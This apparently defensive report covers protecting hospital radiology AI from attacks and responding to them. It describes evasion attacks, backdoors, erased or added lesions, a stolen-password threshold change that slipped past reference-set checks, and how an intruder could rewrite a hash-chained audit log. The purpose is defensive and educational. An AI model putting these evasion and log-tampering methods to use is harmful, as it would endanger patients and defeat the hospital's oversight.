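The figure for the backdoor assumes that it hides every pneumothorax on that scanner. The tool would then miss all of the roughly eight cases in the first month, instead of the usual one or so. A backdoor that hid only one in ten would take much longer to find. The figures for the first two attacks assume that the software hasn't learned to recognise the reference images.

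Some authors treat monitoring as a security measure. Joseph (2025), in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI*, lists drift and anomaly detection among the defences against attacks on health care AI. In Joseph's proposed routine, a large enough change opens an incident ticket, and a breach of a safety limit triggers a return to the previous version or to shadow mode. Fully automatic rollback would be risky because an attacker could trigger it to restore an old version with a known weakness. When radiologists read every image, it is safer to automatically hide the tool's results and alert a person.

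Monitoring becomes harder when AI reports X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals can then no longer audit disagreements between the two, and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has called normal. If they read 5%, and an attacker has hidden disease in five patients' X-rays, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the five is only 23%. Random sampling would therefore be a weak defence against a targeted attack, though a reasonable check for drift.

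### How many hospitals monitor, and what it costs

Figures on how many hospitals monitor their radiology AI are sparse and somewhat old. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe in 2024 and found monitoring at an early stage, mainly because most of their AI projects weren't yet in full clinical use. Chow and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. Interviewees who did monitor their AI most commonly compared old AI results with reports by hand and rarely used automated or statistical methods. The main obstacles included a lack of staff and time.

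Hospitals can't assume that manufacturers will monitor a model after sale. Stogiannos and colleagues report that vendors don't always carry out the surveillance expected of them. The Royal College's guidance includes questions a hospital can ask its supplier, such as how the supplier monitors for declining performance and whether it collects incident reports from all its customers.

Assess-AI fees range from $1,500 for the smallest organisations to $12,500 for the largest, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations. Organisations new to the ACR's registries also pay a one-time fee of $500. The ACR doesn't specify in its published schedule whether the main fee is annual. The fees don't cover staff time, which Coombs and colleagues expect to be needed mostly at the start and around scanner upgrades or new model versions.

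A hospital can begin with much less. Reviewing 125 pneumothorax cases by hand every quarter would take a radiologist about four hours at two minutes a case, plus the time to find them. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that an audit meant only to detect change may not need an expert to settle every disagreement, as long as staff use the same method each time. Running the reference set takes even less staff time once it is automated. A hospital with very little time should probably start with the reference set and the weekly flag rate, because together they address the two highest-scoring attacks in the threat model.

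## What clinicians can and cannot catch

Monitoring can reveal an attack on hundreds of patients within days, but it does very little when an attacker alters a single patient's X-ray. The remaining check is then the radiologist who reads the image, and its value depends on when the radiologist sees the AI's answer and whether the image is genuine.

### Levels of human oversight

In their July 2026 review, Venugopal and colleagues describe five levels of human oversight for radiology AI, from "in the loop" to "out of the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines three of them. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and handles exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In a parallel loop, a person and the AI each read the case, and someone compares their answers. With humans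 out of the loop, the AI's result takes effect without a clinician.

| Level | Wrong AI answer on a genuine image | Altered image | Changed settings or replaced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Can stop it, if the clinician reads the image as well as the answer | Seldom stops it | May notice after several wrong answers |
| Parallel loop | Good chance of stopping it | Seldom stops it | Sees more disagreements |
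| On the loop | Stops it only if something marks the case as an exception | Misses it | Notices if the alarms work |
| Over the loop | Misses it | Misses it | Notices, but late |
| Out of the loop | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The top row depends on the clinician actually looking. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that requiring a person to approve every output provides no oversight if they do so as a matter of routine.

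A hospital can be at several levels at once. In the example hospital, a radiologist reads every chest X-ray, but nobody approves the order of the worklist, and staff check it only through daily and weekly counts. A radiologist therefore still has a chance to catch a false "no finding", but a deleted alert delays the patient without anyone deciding that the patient should wait.

Venugopal and colleagues favour the on-the-loop level as a practical balance between workload and risk. This level is reasonable for drift but weaker against a targeted attack, because an evasion attack makes a dangerous case look ordinary. If radiologists read only the X-rays that the tool flagged or marked as low-confidence, they would never see one that it had wrongly labelled "no finding" with high confidence.

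### Wrong answers and false images

If an evasion attack makes the tool miss a pneumothorax, the collapsed lung is still visible, so a radiologist who reads the X-ray independently can overrule the tool. If the attacker instead erases the pneumothorax from the X-ray, the tool correctly reports that the image shows none, and the radiologist has no reason to overrule it even though the patient has a collapsed lung. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* similarly distinguishes between a model that misreads a real image and an image that is itself synthetic.

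Radiologists do correct many of the AI's wrong answers on genuine images. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) cites studies of lung nodules on chest X-rays in which radiologists' review roughly halved the AI's false-positive rate, from 5.8–27.6% to 2.4–12.6%. These figures don't cover nodules that the AI missed, which are harder to correct because there is no mark on the image to check.

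### How well radiologists recognise synthetic X-rays

In the best-known recent test, a study in *Radiology* led by Tordjman (March 2026), 17 radiologists from six countries viewed 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. In the first phase, they rated the quality of 154 X-rays and diagnosed each one, without knowing that ChatGPT had generated 77 of them. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 reported AI-generated images.

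The 41% in the headlines refers to those seven radiologists. MedBound Times' *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots* wrongly reports that radiologists identified fake images 41% of the time, and the wording in The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* could mean either the share of radiologists or the share of images. A radiologist could be among the seven after noticing only a few of the 77 fakes, so a hospital can't use the 41% to estimate what share of fakes an unsuspecting radiologist would catch.

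*AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026) reports that once the radiologists knew about the fakes, their average accuracy in telling real images from fake ones was 75%, with individual scores from 59% to 92%. They averaged 70% on the other 110 images, a second set of chest X-rays, half of them genuine and half generated by a specialised model, RoentGen. RSNA (2026) gives 62% to 78% as the range of scores on that set, but in the study's abstract those numbers are the 95% confidence interval for the average. Years of experience made no difference, although specialists in bones and joints did better than others. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reported that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on real and fake images alike.

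The study measured how convincing the synthetic X-rays looked, and random guessing would have been correct half the time. It couldn't test whether the fakes would go undetected in a hospital's records, because a wholly synthetic X-ray has no associated patient, symptoms or earlier examinations.

An attacker can make a more convincing fake by starting from a real X-ray. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, showed four radiologists 320 real X-rays with disease and 1,280 synthetic ones from two newer general-purpose models. The models made half of the synthetic images from a text description alone and the other half by adding disease to a real, normal X-ray. The radiologists caught 56% of the images made from text alone but only 34% of those made from real X-rays, and they wrongly called 7.6% of the real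 X-rays synthetic.

The radiologists recognised fake pneumothoraces more easily than fakes of the other three diseases, but they caught only about 42% of those added to a real X-ray. The study didn't include images with a pneumothorax erased, the attack in the example hospital's threat model.

At a false alarm rate of 7.6%, the example hospital's radiologists would suspect 3,800 genuine X-rays a year, or about ten a day. If someone altered ten X-rays that year, the radiologists would catch three or four of them. In practice they would probably suspect fewer images and catch fewer fakes, because 80% of the images in the study were synthetic and the study's radiologists were looking for them.

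Results are no better for other types of scan. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a July 2026 study in which 182 radiologists recognised 75% of synthetic images overall and 70% of synthetic CT images. The test contained only 30 images, so its comparisons between types of scan are weak. *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* reports that two neuroradiologists could barely distinguish synthetic MRI images from real ones, labelling 19.3% of the synthetic images and 16.7% of the real ones as synthetic.

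### Earlier studies of cancers added and removed

In 2021, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* tested changes to the part of a mammogram that matters for diagnosis. The researchers trained one image generator to add signs of cancer and another to remove them. The AI had classified 363 of the unaltered images correctly, and it changed its answer on the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer changed the answer in 42 of 44 cases, and adding them changed it in 209 of 319.

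Five breast radiologists judged whether each of 436 mammograms, half of them altered, was real. They caught between 29% and 71% of the altered images. They didn't have to make a diagnosis, and they saw reduced-resolution images without the patient's history or earlier mammograms. The study therefore shows whether radiologists can spot an altered image when asked, but provides little evidence of how alterations would affect their diagnoses.

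*CT-GAN* (2019), by Mirsky and colleagues, tested whether tampered CT scans would mislead radiologists. Three radiologists with two to seven years of experience looked for lung cancer in 80 scans, without knowing that the researchers had added cancers to 30 and removed them from another 30. The radiologists reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added cancers, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with removed cancers. An AI model that had helped win a $1 million competition did no better on the added cancers, and missed the removed cancers in 26 of 30 scans.

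The published success rates for the attack are 99.2% for adding cancers and 95.8% for removing them. The rates calculated from the counts for the radiologists alone are 98.9% and 90%. In a second trial with 20 scans, the radiologists knew about the attack. Its success rate fell to 70% for added cancers but was still 90% for removed ones, so the warning did little or nothing to help them detect that a cancer had been removed.

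Cruder alterations are easier to spot. When Mirsky and colleagues pasted cancers from other scans into ten healthy ones, one of the radiologists identified all ten but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. Reviewing the 20 scans took about two hours, far longer than a busy department could spend looking for forgeries.

| Study | Radiologists | What was false | Without a warning | When looking for fakes |
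|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tordjman | 17 | Whole X-rays | 7 radiologists noticed fakes | 75% and 70% of all images classified correctly |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | Whole X-rays, or disease added to real ones | Not tested | 56% and 34% of fakes caught |
| 2021 mammography study | 5 | Cancer added or removed | Not tested | 29% to 71% of fakes caught |
| *CT-GAN* | 3 | Cancer added or removed | 1 of 90 and 9 of 90 readings gave the true diagnosis | Attack succeeded 70% and 90% of the time |

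None of these studies gave radiologists earlier scans of the same patient, so the results may underestimate what a radiologist with a full record could catch. They may also overestimate it, because in daily work hardly any images are fake and nobody is looking for them.

### How the AI's answer changes what radiologists see

An evasion attack leaves the disease visible, so radiologists should have their best chance of stopping this kind of attack, but automation bias reduces that chance. A July 2026 study in *Radiology* measured the effect of this bias when AI wrongly cleared mammograms. The test set had 60 cases, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm, according to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026).

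AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI missed the cancer, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they looked less often and for less time. If the same happened with chest X-rays, an evasion attack would make radiologists perform worse than they would without AI.

That assumption is far from certain, since the AI was wrong in nearly half of the cases and a mammogram is a different kind of task. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, concludes that hospitals should account for this harm from missed cancers when they set the AI's threshold. A lower threshold would produce fewer ordinary misses and more false alarms, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who can push a score below it.

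Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
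|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. A real product would probably be wrong less often, which might make radiologists trust it more.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used a commercial product and found a larger difference between groups. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without the AI, which raised false alarms on half of the scans. The least experienced readers were certain that 63% of the falsely marked places were normal when they read without AI, but only 23% when they read with it. The figure for the most experienced readers stayed at 63%. The study didn't test missed aneurysms, but many readers told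 the researchers they assumed the software rarely missed any, and an evasion attack exploits that assumption.

Experience therefore seems to help radiologists resist a wrong answer from the AI, but not recognise a false image. A department where trainees read alone at night is most vulnerable to wrong answers then. It could have a senior radiologist review the night's X-rays in the morning, starting with those on which the AI found nothing.

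### Whether to show the AI result before or after reading

Radiology AI usually shows its answer in one of three ways, which *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* defines by the AI's role. An AI second reader gives its answer after the radiologist has read the image, a concurrent reader gives it during the reading, and a first reader marks places for the radiologist to check.

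Showing the AI's answer first can save time. Kim and colleagues told their radiologists to look at the AI's marks before the original images, and average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds per scan. In the pilot study *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), showing marks during reading made radiologists take longer on chest X-rays and changed how they searched the lungs. Neither study compared all three orders using wrong AI answers, so the evidence doesn't establish which order is safest.

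There is still a strong case for radiologists reading the image before they see the AI's answer, because the answer then can't influence them. This makes the two opinions independent enough for a disagreement to be informative. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* suggests that radiologists first read unaided and record their impression in writing before the AI's answer appears. If a radiologist first recorded "pneumothorax" but then reported "normal", an auditor can see that the AI may have changed a correct answer.

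Reading the images before seeing the AI's output doesn't remove the bias, since the radiologist can still defer to the AI afterwards. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainees why they revised their mammogram readings after seeing the AI's output. Sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A sensible rule is to require a short explanation whenever a radiologist withdraws a finding after seeing the AI's answer.

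It is also hard to hide the result of a tool that sorts the worklist. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, radiologists could see in the worklist which examinations the AI had tagged as normal. Some read all of those together in the AI's viewer, which had a tab for reading them quickly, and then switched to other software for the rest. In the example hospital, the routine queue holds the cases on which the tool found nothing, and every radiologist soon learns this. The hospital can hide the tool's marks in PACS until the radiologist saves a first impression, but it can't fully hide the worklist order without losing the tool's main benefit.

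### Second readers and adjudication

A second reader may notice disease that the first reader and the AI both missed. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this with 220 women and four second readers. The first reader was either an AI or one of five radiologists. The second readers saw the first reader's marks and could accept, dismiss or add to them. They corrected 20 of 52 missed cancers and 193 of 394 false alarms, but also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had found.

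Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion if it came from AI rather than a person. Most of this effect came from false alarms, where the AI's mark gives the reader something to reject, so the result does not necessarily contradict the studies of automation bias. The correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when second readers were told whether AI or a person had made the first reading, so hospitals should clearly label AI opinions, which they can do at no cost.

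At a realistic cancer rate, the AI-first arrangement would recall 208 of every 1,000 women for further tests, compared with 168 when a radiologist read first. Its sensitivity was also lower, at 85.2% compared with 90.7%.

A second reader gives limited help against altered images. The radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study agreed only slightly about which edited X-rays were fake, so two of them would catch more fakes than one would alone. If each independently caught 34%, at least one of them would catch 56%. But at least one would also suspect about 15% of genuine X-rays, up from 7.6% for a single reader.

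A hospital can save time by having a second radiologist review only the X-rays on which the first radiologist and the tool disagree. The example hospital's tool flags about 2,000 X-rays a year, of which 450 show a pneumothorax, and it misses another 50 that do. If the first radiologist is always right, there will be 1,600 disagreements. The 50 in which the radiologist finds a pneumothorax and the tool doesn't are the most useful for detecting an evasion attack, and reviewing them would take less than two hours a year.

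*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images, points out that adjudication can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them. An altered image leads the AI and the readers to the same error, so the case never reaches the adjudicator.

### Earlier scans and the patient

Radiologists can sometimes catch a convincing fake by comparing it with another image. Wang and colleagues took the edited X-rays that each radiologist had missed and showed each one beside a real X-ray from a different patient with the same disease. The radiologists then picked out the fake 79% of the time for one model and 84% for the other. They knew that one X-ray in each pair was fake, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

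*Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* found a much smaller benefit. Participants were right 67.4% of the time with pairs of images and 63.7% with single ones. Neither study tested whether radiologists do better when they compare a patient's current scan with the previous one, as they normally would.

Comparing a scan with the patient's earlier ones should work best for diseases that change slowly. If a lung nodule that was 12 mm wide last year has vanished without treatment, the radiologist has reason to ask why, and an attacker would have to alter the old scan as well to prevent this. A pneumothorax can develop in minutes, so a normal X-ray from last year is little help in judging whether one that appears on today's X-ray is real.

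For a pneumothorax, the patient's condition is better evidence than the X-ray. Someone with sudden chest pain, low oxygen and no breath sounds on one side needs attention even if the X-ray looks normal. The emergency doctor can ask for an ultrasound or repeat the X-ray on a different machine, which takes a few minutes. An attacker who altered one stored image would not control the new one. Hospitals should encourage doctors to question a result that doesn't fit the patient's condition, whether or not anyone suspects tampering.

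### Planted test cases and training

A hospital can measure how well its radiologists resist wrong AI answers by planting test cases in the worklist. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Each year, the hospital might plant 100 old X-rays with a known pneumothorax, all showing a false "no finding" from the tool. If radiologists found 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would be about 83% to 94%. At two minutes per X-ray, the reading would take a little over three hours a year.

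The reader studies support this only indirectly, because they show that wrong answers affect radiologists but not that regular tests make them more careful in daily work. Test cases need fictitious identities, and the system must withdraw them before a report reaches any doctor. The hospital should tell radiologists that the programme exists and use the results to improve the workflow, because a test that feels like a trap may make people hide their mistakes.

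Training radiologists to recognise altered images has had mixed results. In the 2021 mammography study, the five radiologists spent 19 to 32 minutes looking at 100 sets of images, each containing a genuine mammogram, its altered version and the difference between them. They then judged a new set of 440 images.

| Radiologist's experience | Altered images caught, before → after | Genuine images recognised, before → after |
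|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

On average, the five radiologists caught 49% of altered images instead of 46%, and recognised 78% of genuine ones instead of 83%. Only one clearly improved overall. The researchers suspect that better training would help, since nobody explained the differences to the radiologists.

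Tordjman has described typical signs of synthetic X-rays, such as overly smooth bones, very straight spines and fractures on only one side of a bone. These signs are worth knowing but may become less common, because newer generators can keep the bones and texture of a real X-ray and change only the disease. Learning how a particular AI tool fails is probably a better use of clinicians' time, since those failures will occur even if nobody attacks the hospital.

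The table compares the arrangements for the example hospital, assuming two minutes for each extra reading and 20 radiologists.

| Arrangement | Against a wrong AI answer | Against an altered image | Extra time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording an impression before seeing the AI | Probably good | None | 139 hours, at 10 seconds per X-ray |
| Second reader for every X-ray | Good | Some | 1,667 hours |
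| Adjudicating all disagreements | Good, if the first reading is independent | None | 53 hours |
| Comparing earlier scans | Some | Good for slow diseases, poor for pneumothorax | Little, where radiologists already do it |
| 100 planted test cases | Measures the problem | None | 3 hours, plus preparation |
| Half an hour of training each | Some | Little | 10 hours |

The hospital could start with the first impression, adjudication and planted cases, which together take about 195 hours. A second reader for every X-ray would take more than eight times as many hours and still wouldn't reliably catch an erased pneumothorax.

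### Whether radiologists are the last line of defence

Cuocolo called the radiologist "the ultimate security layer" at the European Congress of Radiology and advised colleagues to check the raw pixels as well as the AI's overlay, AuntMinnieEurope reported. Checking the pixels helps against wrong answers, because the overlay may be false while the pixels are genuine. It also works against hidden commands, which affect a language model but don't change what the radiologist sees in the lung.

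A radiologist's review doesn't work as a safeguard when the pixels are false. The radiologist can check an image only against medical knowledge and the patient's record, and a well-made alteration is consistent with both. A digital signature can show that the pixels changed after signing, which a radiologist can't reliably detect by eye.

Later tests can sometimes reveal tampering that radiologists miss. If an attacker adds a cancer to a scan, a biopsy will probably find none, but the patient will have gone through a frightening and risky procedure. The radiologists in *CT-GAN* thought a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. If an attacker removes a cancer, no further test follows, and the cancer may be discovered only when the patient gets worse. Removal is therefore the more dangerous attack, and it is also the one that a warning barely helped those radiologists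 detect.

Calling radiologists the last line of defence may also be unfair, because a radiologist who has a minute per X-ray and no way to verify a signature can't reasonably be blamed for missing a forgery. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. They recommend at least three layers of oversight, in which clinicians correct individual results, developers or other specialists look for patterns across many cases, and compliance staff enforce rules and contracts.

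### When AI replaces a reader

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In cancer screening trials, AI support has reduced radiologists' workload by up to 44% with at least as many cancers found, according to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*. This helps where radiologists are scarce, but the trials don't test what happens when someone attacks the AI.

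Suppose two radiologists each find 80% of cancers and their misses are independent. Together they find 96%. If an AI replaces one of them and an evasion attack makes it miss every cancer, the remaining radiologist finds 80%, so the number of missed cancers rises from 4 to 20 in every 100. The number could be higher if the radiologist sees the AI's false all-clear before reading the scan. If an attack instead erases the cancer from the image, replacing the second radiologist with an AI makes little difference, because both radiologists would probably have missed the cancer anyway.

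The risk is greater when the AI clears normal scans alone. According to HLTH (2026), an industry publication, vendors now sell autonomous reading products with the EU's CE mark. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar argue for clearly separating the work of AI and radiologists, because combining them has so far brought less benefit than expected. Separation would avoid automation bias, but if it means that the AI handles some cases alone, no radiologist would be there to overrule a false "normal".

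Evidence for autonomous reading often relies on negative predictive value, the share of "normal" results that are correct. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports that an AI tested on more than 30,000 mammographic examinations matched radiologists on this measure but raised more false alarms. When disease is rare, the measure is almost useless for detecting tampering. In the example hospital, 99.9% of the tool's "no finding" results are correct. If an attacker changed the settings so that the tool found only half as many pneumothoraces, the figure would still be 99.4%, and even a tool that never flagged anything would score 99%.

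A hospital that wants autonomous reading should therefore first require the safeguards that don't depend on a reader, especially signed images and a nightly reference set. It should exclude patients whose symptoms suggest an emergency, and could let a second, independently trained model override a "normal" result. It also needs enough radiologists to take over if it switches the tool off. In the example hospital, reading the 48,000 X-rays that the tool doesn't flag would take about four and a half hours a day at two minutes each. If the hospital has cut those hours from its staffing, it will be under pressure to keep using the tool even when it suspects tampering.

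## Keeping audit logs and responding to suspected tampering

When the example hospital suspects tampering and switches its tool off, staff have to find out what happened and which patients it affected. They can do this only if they were already keeping good records, most importantly an audit log, a time-stamped record of who or what accessed, changed or produced data in a system.

### What to record for each AI result

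A good log lets an investigator reconstruct a single AI result months later. For one chest X-ray, it should contain:

| What to record | Example | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Image hash and source | Hash of the X-ray as it arrived, scanner 3 | Whether PACS still holds the image that the tool analysed |
| Model version and hash | Version 4.2, hash of the model file | Whether the approved model was running |
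| Settings | Flag scores of 0.50 or more | Whether someone had changed them |
| Output | Score 0.31, "no finding" | Whether the same result reached PACS and the RIS |
| Times | Received 09:14, result sent 09:15, opened 09:52 | What happened first, and how long the patient waited |
| User | The radiologist's account | Who saw the result |
| Clinician's response | Reported a pneumothorax | Whether the radiologist accepted or overruled the tool |

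The log should also record events that aren't tied to a single X-ray, such as logins, failed logins, changes to settings, updates, restarts, deletions and access to the log itself. A non-binding guide to AI logs from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) lists most of these. It also suggests recording response times and memory and processor use, which could reveal added software. Its general list doesn't include whether a person accepted the AI's answer, but the hospital can work this out by comparing the final report with the tool's output.

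The log should record two hashes for each image, one of the whole file and one of the pixels alone. Staff often correct a name or another header field, which changes the first hash but not the second. The scanner, PACS, platform and RIS should also take their time from the same clock. If the platform's clock is ten minutes fast, a change to its settings may appear to come after the wrong answer that the change caused.

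A software inventory can't replace this log. Since October 2024, UK radiation regulations have required healthcare providers to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-ray images. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, it must give the current version and the year it was installed. If the hospital installed an update this year, an investigator couldn't tell from these details which version analysed an X-ray in March.

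### How a chain of hashes exposes edits

An intruder who changes the tool's settings will probably want to remove the evidence from the log. A hash chain makes this harder because each entry's hash covers both its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

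| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10, support account logs in | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:14, support account raises the threshold for scanner 3 from 0.50 to 0.90 | 7c1e | a93f |
| 3 | 02:20, support account logs out | a93f | 2d08 |

If the intruder rewrites entry 2 so that the threshold appears to stay at 0.50, the entry's hash changes to 51b7 and no longer matches the a93f stored in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 causes a similar mismatch.

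An intruder with full control of the platform can get around this by recalculating every later hash. Entry 3 then ends in, say, e6c4, and the altered chain looks consistent. The intruder could also delete the latest entries. Staff can detect either change only if another system holds a copy of the original last hash, 2d08. The platform should therefore send each entry immediately to a separate log server, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. The server needs its own administrator accounts, or one stolen password could open both systems. The server should also raise an alarm if entries stop arriving.

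Some researchers have proposed keeping medical logs on a blockchain, which is a hash chain that several organisations hold jointly. No single participant can rewrite it, so it could help in a dispute where the hospital might have a reason to alter the log, such as a negligence claim. It adds little protection against an outside intruder if the hospital already has a well-separated log server, and the partners have to run and govern it together. Personal data is also hard to delete when the retention period ends, unless the shared chain contains only hashes. A hospital can get much of the benefit by sending each day's last hash to an outside timestamp service. None of these methods can detect an entry that was false from the start.

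### Rules on logging and retention

In its February 2026 guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers design devices to detect and record security events, such as configuration changes, login attempts, network anomalies and unusual traffic, and to store the log files securely off the device. Manufacturers should also log any return to an older software version and explain where the logs are, how the device archives or overwrites them, and how automated software can read them. The logging recommendations don't include a retention period. They also focus on security events, so a manufacturer could follow them all without logging which image led to which answer, and the hospital has to ask for that record separately.

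The EU's AI Act is closer to what an investigator needs. Its main logging rule, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so manufacturers of imaging AI must decide which events are relevant. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on AI logging, may make this clearer, but publication is not expected until May 2027.

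From August 2028, manufacturers of imaging devices and the hospitals that use them must each keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's duty. Six months is too short for poisoning that might go unnoticed for a year. Keeping logs for two years would allow for such a delay and leave time to investigate.

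The DICOM standard defines a common format for audit messages. Each message identifies the event, the time, the outcome, the people and machines involved and, where relevant, the patient and examination. The events include logins, searches, transfers, deletions and security alerts. IHE, an initiative that specifies how hospital systems should use existing standards together, describes how systems send these messages to a central repository in its Audit Trail and Node Authentication profile. This repository can also serve as the separate log server. The messages were designed to track access to records, so they have no standard place for a model's hash, its threshold or the radiologist's response. The hospital also needs the platform's own log, linked to the audit messages by the examination number.

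### A suspected case from alarm to closure

On 1 April, the PACS manager at the example hospital reviews the tool's monthly results by scanner. The tool has missed seven of the eight pneumothoraces that radiologists reported on X-rays from scanner 3, when it would normally miss about one. Its results on the nightly reference set have not changed.

To switch to reading without AI, the lead radiologist hides the tool's results, and radiologists go back to reading X-rays in order of clinical urgency and arrival. The PACS manager also has to stop the RIS from waiting for the "analysis complete" message, or X-rays will stop reaching the worklist.

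To preserve the evidence, the IT security lead disconnects the platform from the network but leaves it running, because a restart would erase its memory. The lead then copies the memory, disk, logs, model file and settings, hashes each copy, and records everyone who handles it. The images on Scanner 3 also need to be preserved that day. James Whitfill, a professor of medicine and senior executive at the Arizona health system HonorHealth, told Keen that most scanners delete images automatically when their storage is full. If the supplier offers to reinstall the tool immediately, the hospital should refuse until it has the copies.

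**Comparing the images.** The PACS manager compares the pixel hashes of the seven X-rays in three places.

| Scanner's copy | PACS copy | Hash in the platform's log | Most likely place of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | None after the scanner |
| A | B | B | Between the scanner and PACS, or in PACS before the analysis |
| A | A | B | Between PACS and the platform |
| A | B | A | In PACS, after the analysis |

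A hash mismatch doesn't prove an attack, since lossy compression also changes pixels. In this case, scanner 3 has deleted two of the seven X-rays, but the hashes of the other five match, so nobody seems to have altered those images after they left the scanner.

**Rerunning the images on a clean model.** The manager takes the approved model file from storage, verifies its hash and runs the images through it on an isolated computer with the approved settings. The clean copy finds six of the seven pneumothoraces. Its scores match those in the platform's log, but the answers differ. For example, one X-ray scored 0.71 both times, but only the clean copy flagged it. This suggests that the problem is the threshold rather than the model. If the clean copy had also missed all seven, the team would have had to consider altered images, a backdoor in the approved model, or a type of case that the tool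 reads poorly.

**Separating an attack from a fault.** The log server still has the entry from 02:14 on 2 March, when the support account raised the threshold for scanner 3. The hospital had booked no work that night, which is suspicious, but an engineer might have selected this hospital by mistake when changing another's settings. The supplier's login records can help settle the question. Keen reports that Benoit Desjardins advises hospitals to include a right to see vendors' logs in their contracts. The supplier finds that no engineer was working and that the login came from an unfamiliar address, so the team records the cause as a probable attack with a stolen password.

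The change also explains why the usual checks failed. All 200 reference X-rays carried another scanner's name, so the new threshold didn't apply to them. Scanner 3 takes only a fifth of the hospital's X-rays, and the loss of six or seven flags a week was within the normal variation.

**Finding and re-reading other patients.** Scanner 3 took about 820 X-rays in those 30 days. The clean model flags 33 of them, while the live tool flagged three. A radiologist who hasn't seen the original reports re-reads the 30 X-rays whose results differ, which takes an hour. Six show the pneumothoraces already known. One shows a pneumothorax that the original radiologist also missed, and the hospital calls that patient in the same day. The other 23 are false alarms.

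Rerunning the model can narrow the search only because the images and the model are intact. If someone had altered the images in PACS, radiologists would have to re-read the scanner's copies of all 820, which would take about 27 hours. If no genuine copy exists, the patient needs a new scan, which can show whether the disease is there now but not whether it was there a month ago. The log entry also saves work by giving the date the settings changed. If the hospital knew only that the settings had been correct six months earlier, it would have to consider 5,000 X-rays.

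**Restoring a known-good version.** The IT security lead first replaces the support password and requires a two-step login to block the attacker. A backup from the previous night would restore the attacker's threshold, so the hospital needs one from before 2 March. *Enhancing cyberattack resiliency through the radiotherapy backup and recovery dashboard tool* also warns that backups of entire applications may contain ransomware and that security staff may quarantine them. The hospital verifies the hashes, reruns the reference set and leaves the tool in shadow mode for a week before the lead radiologist approves its return.

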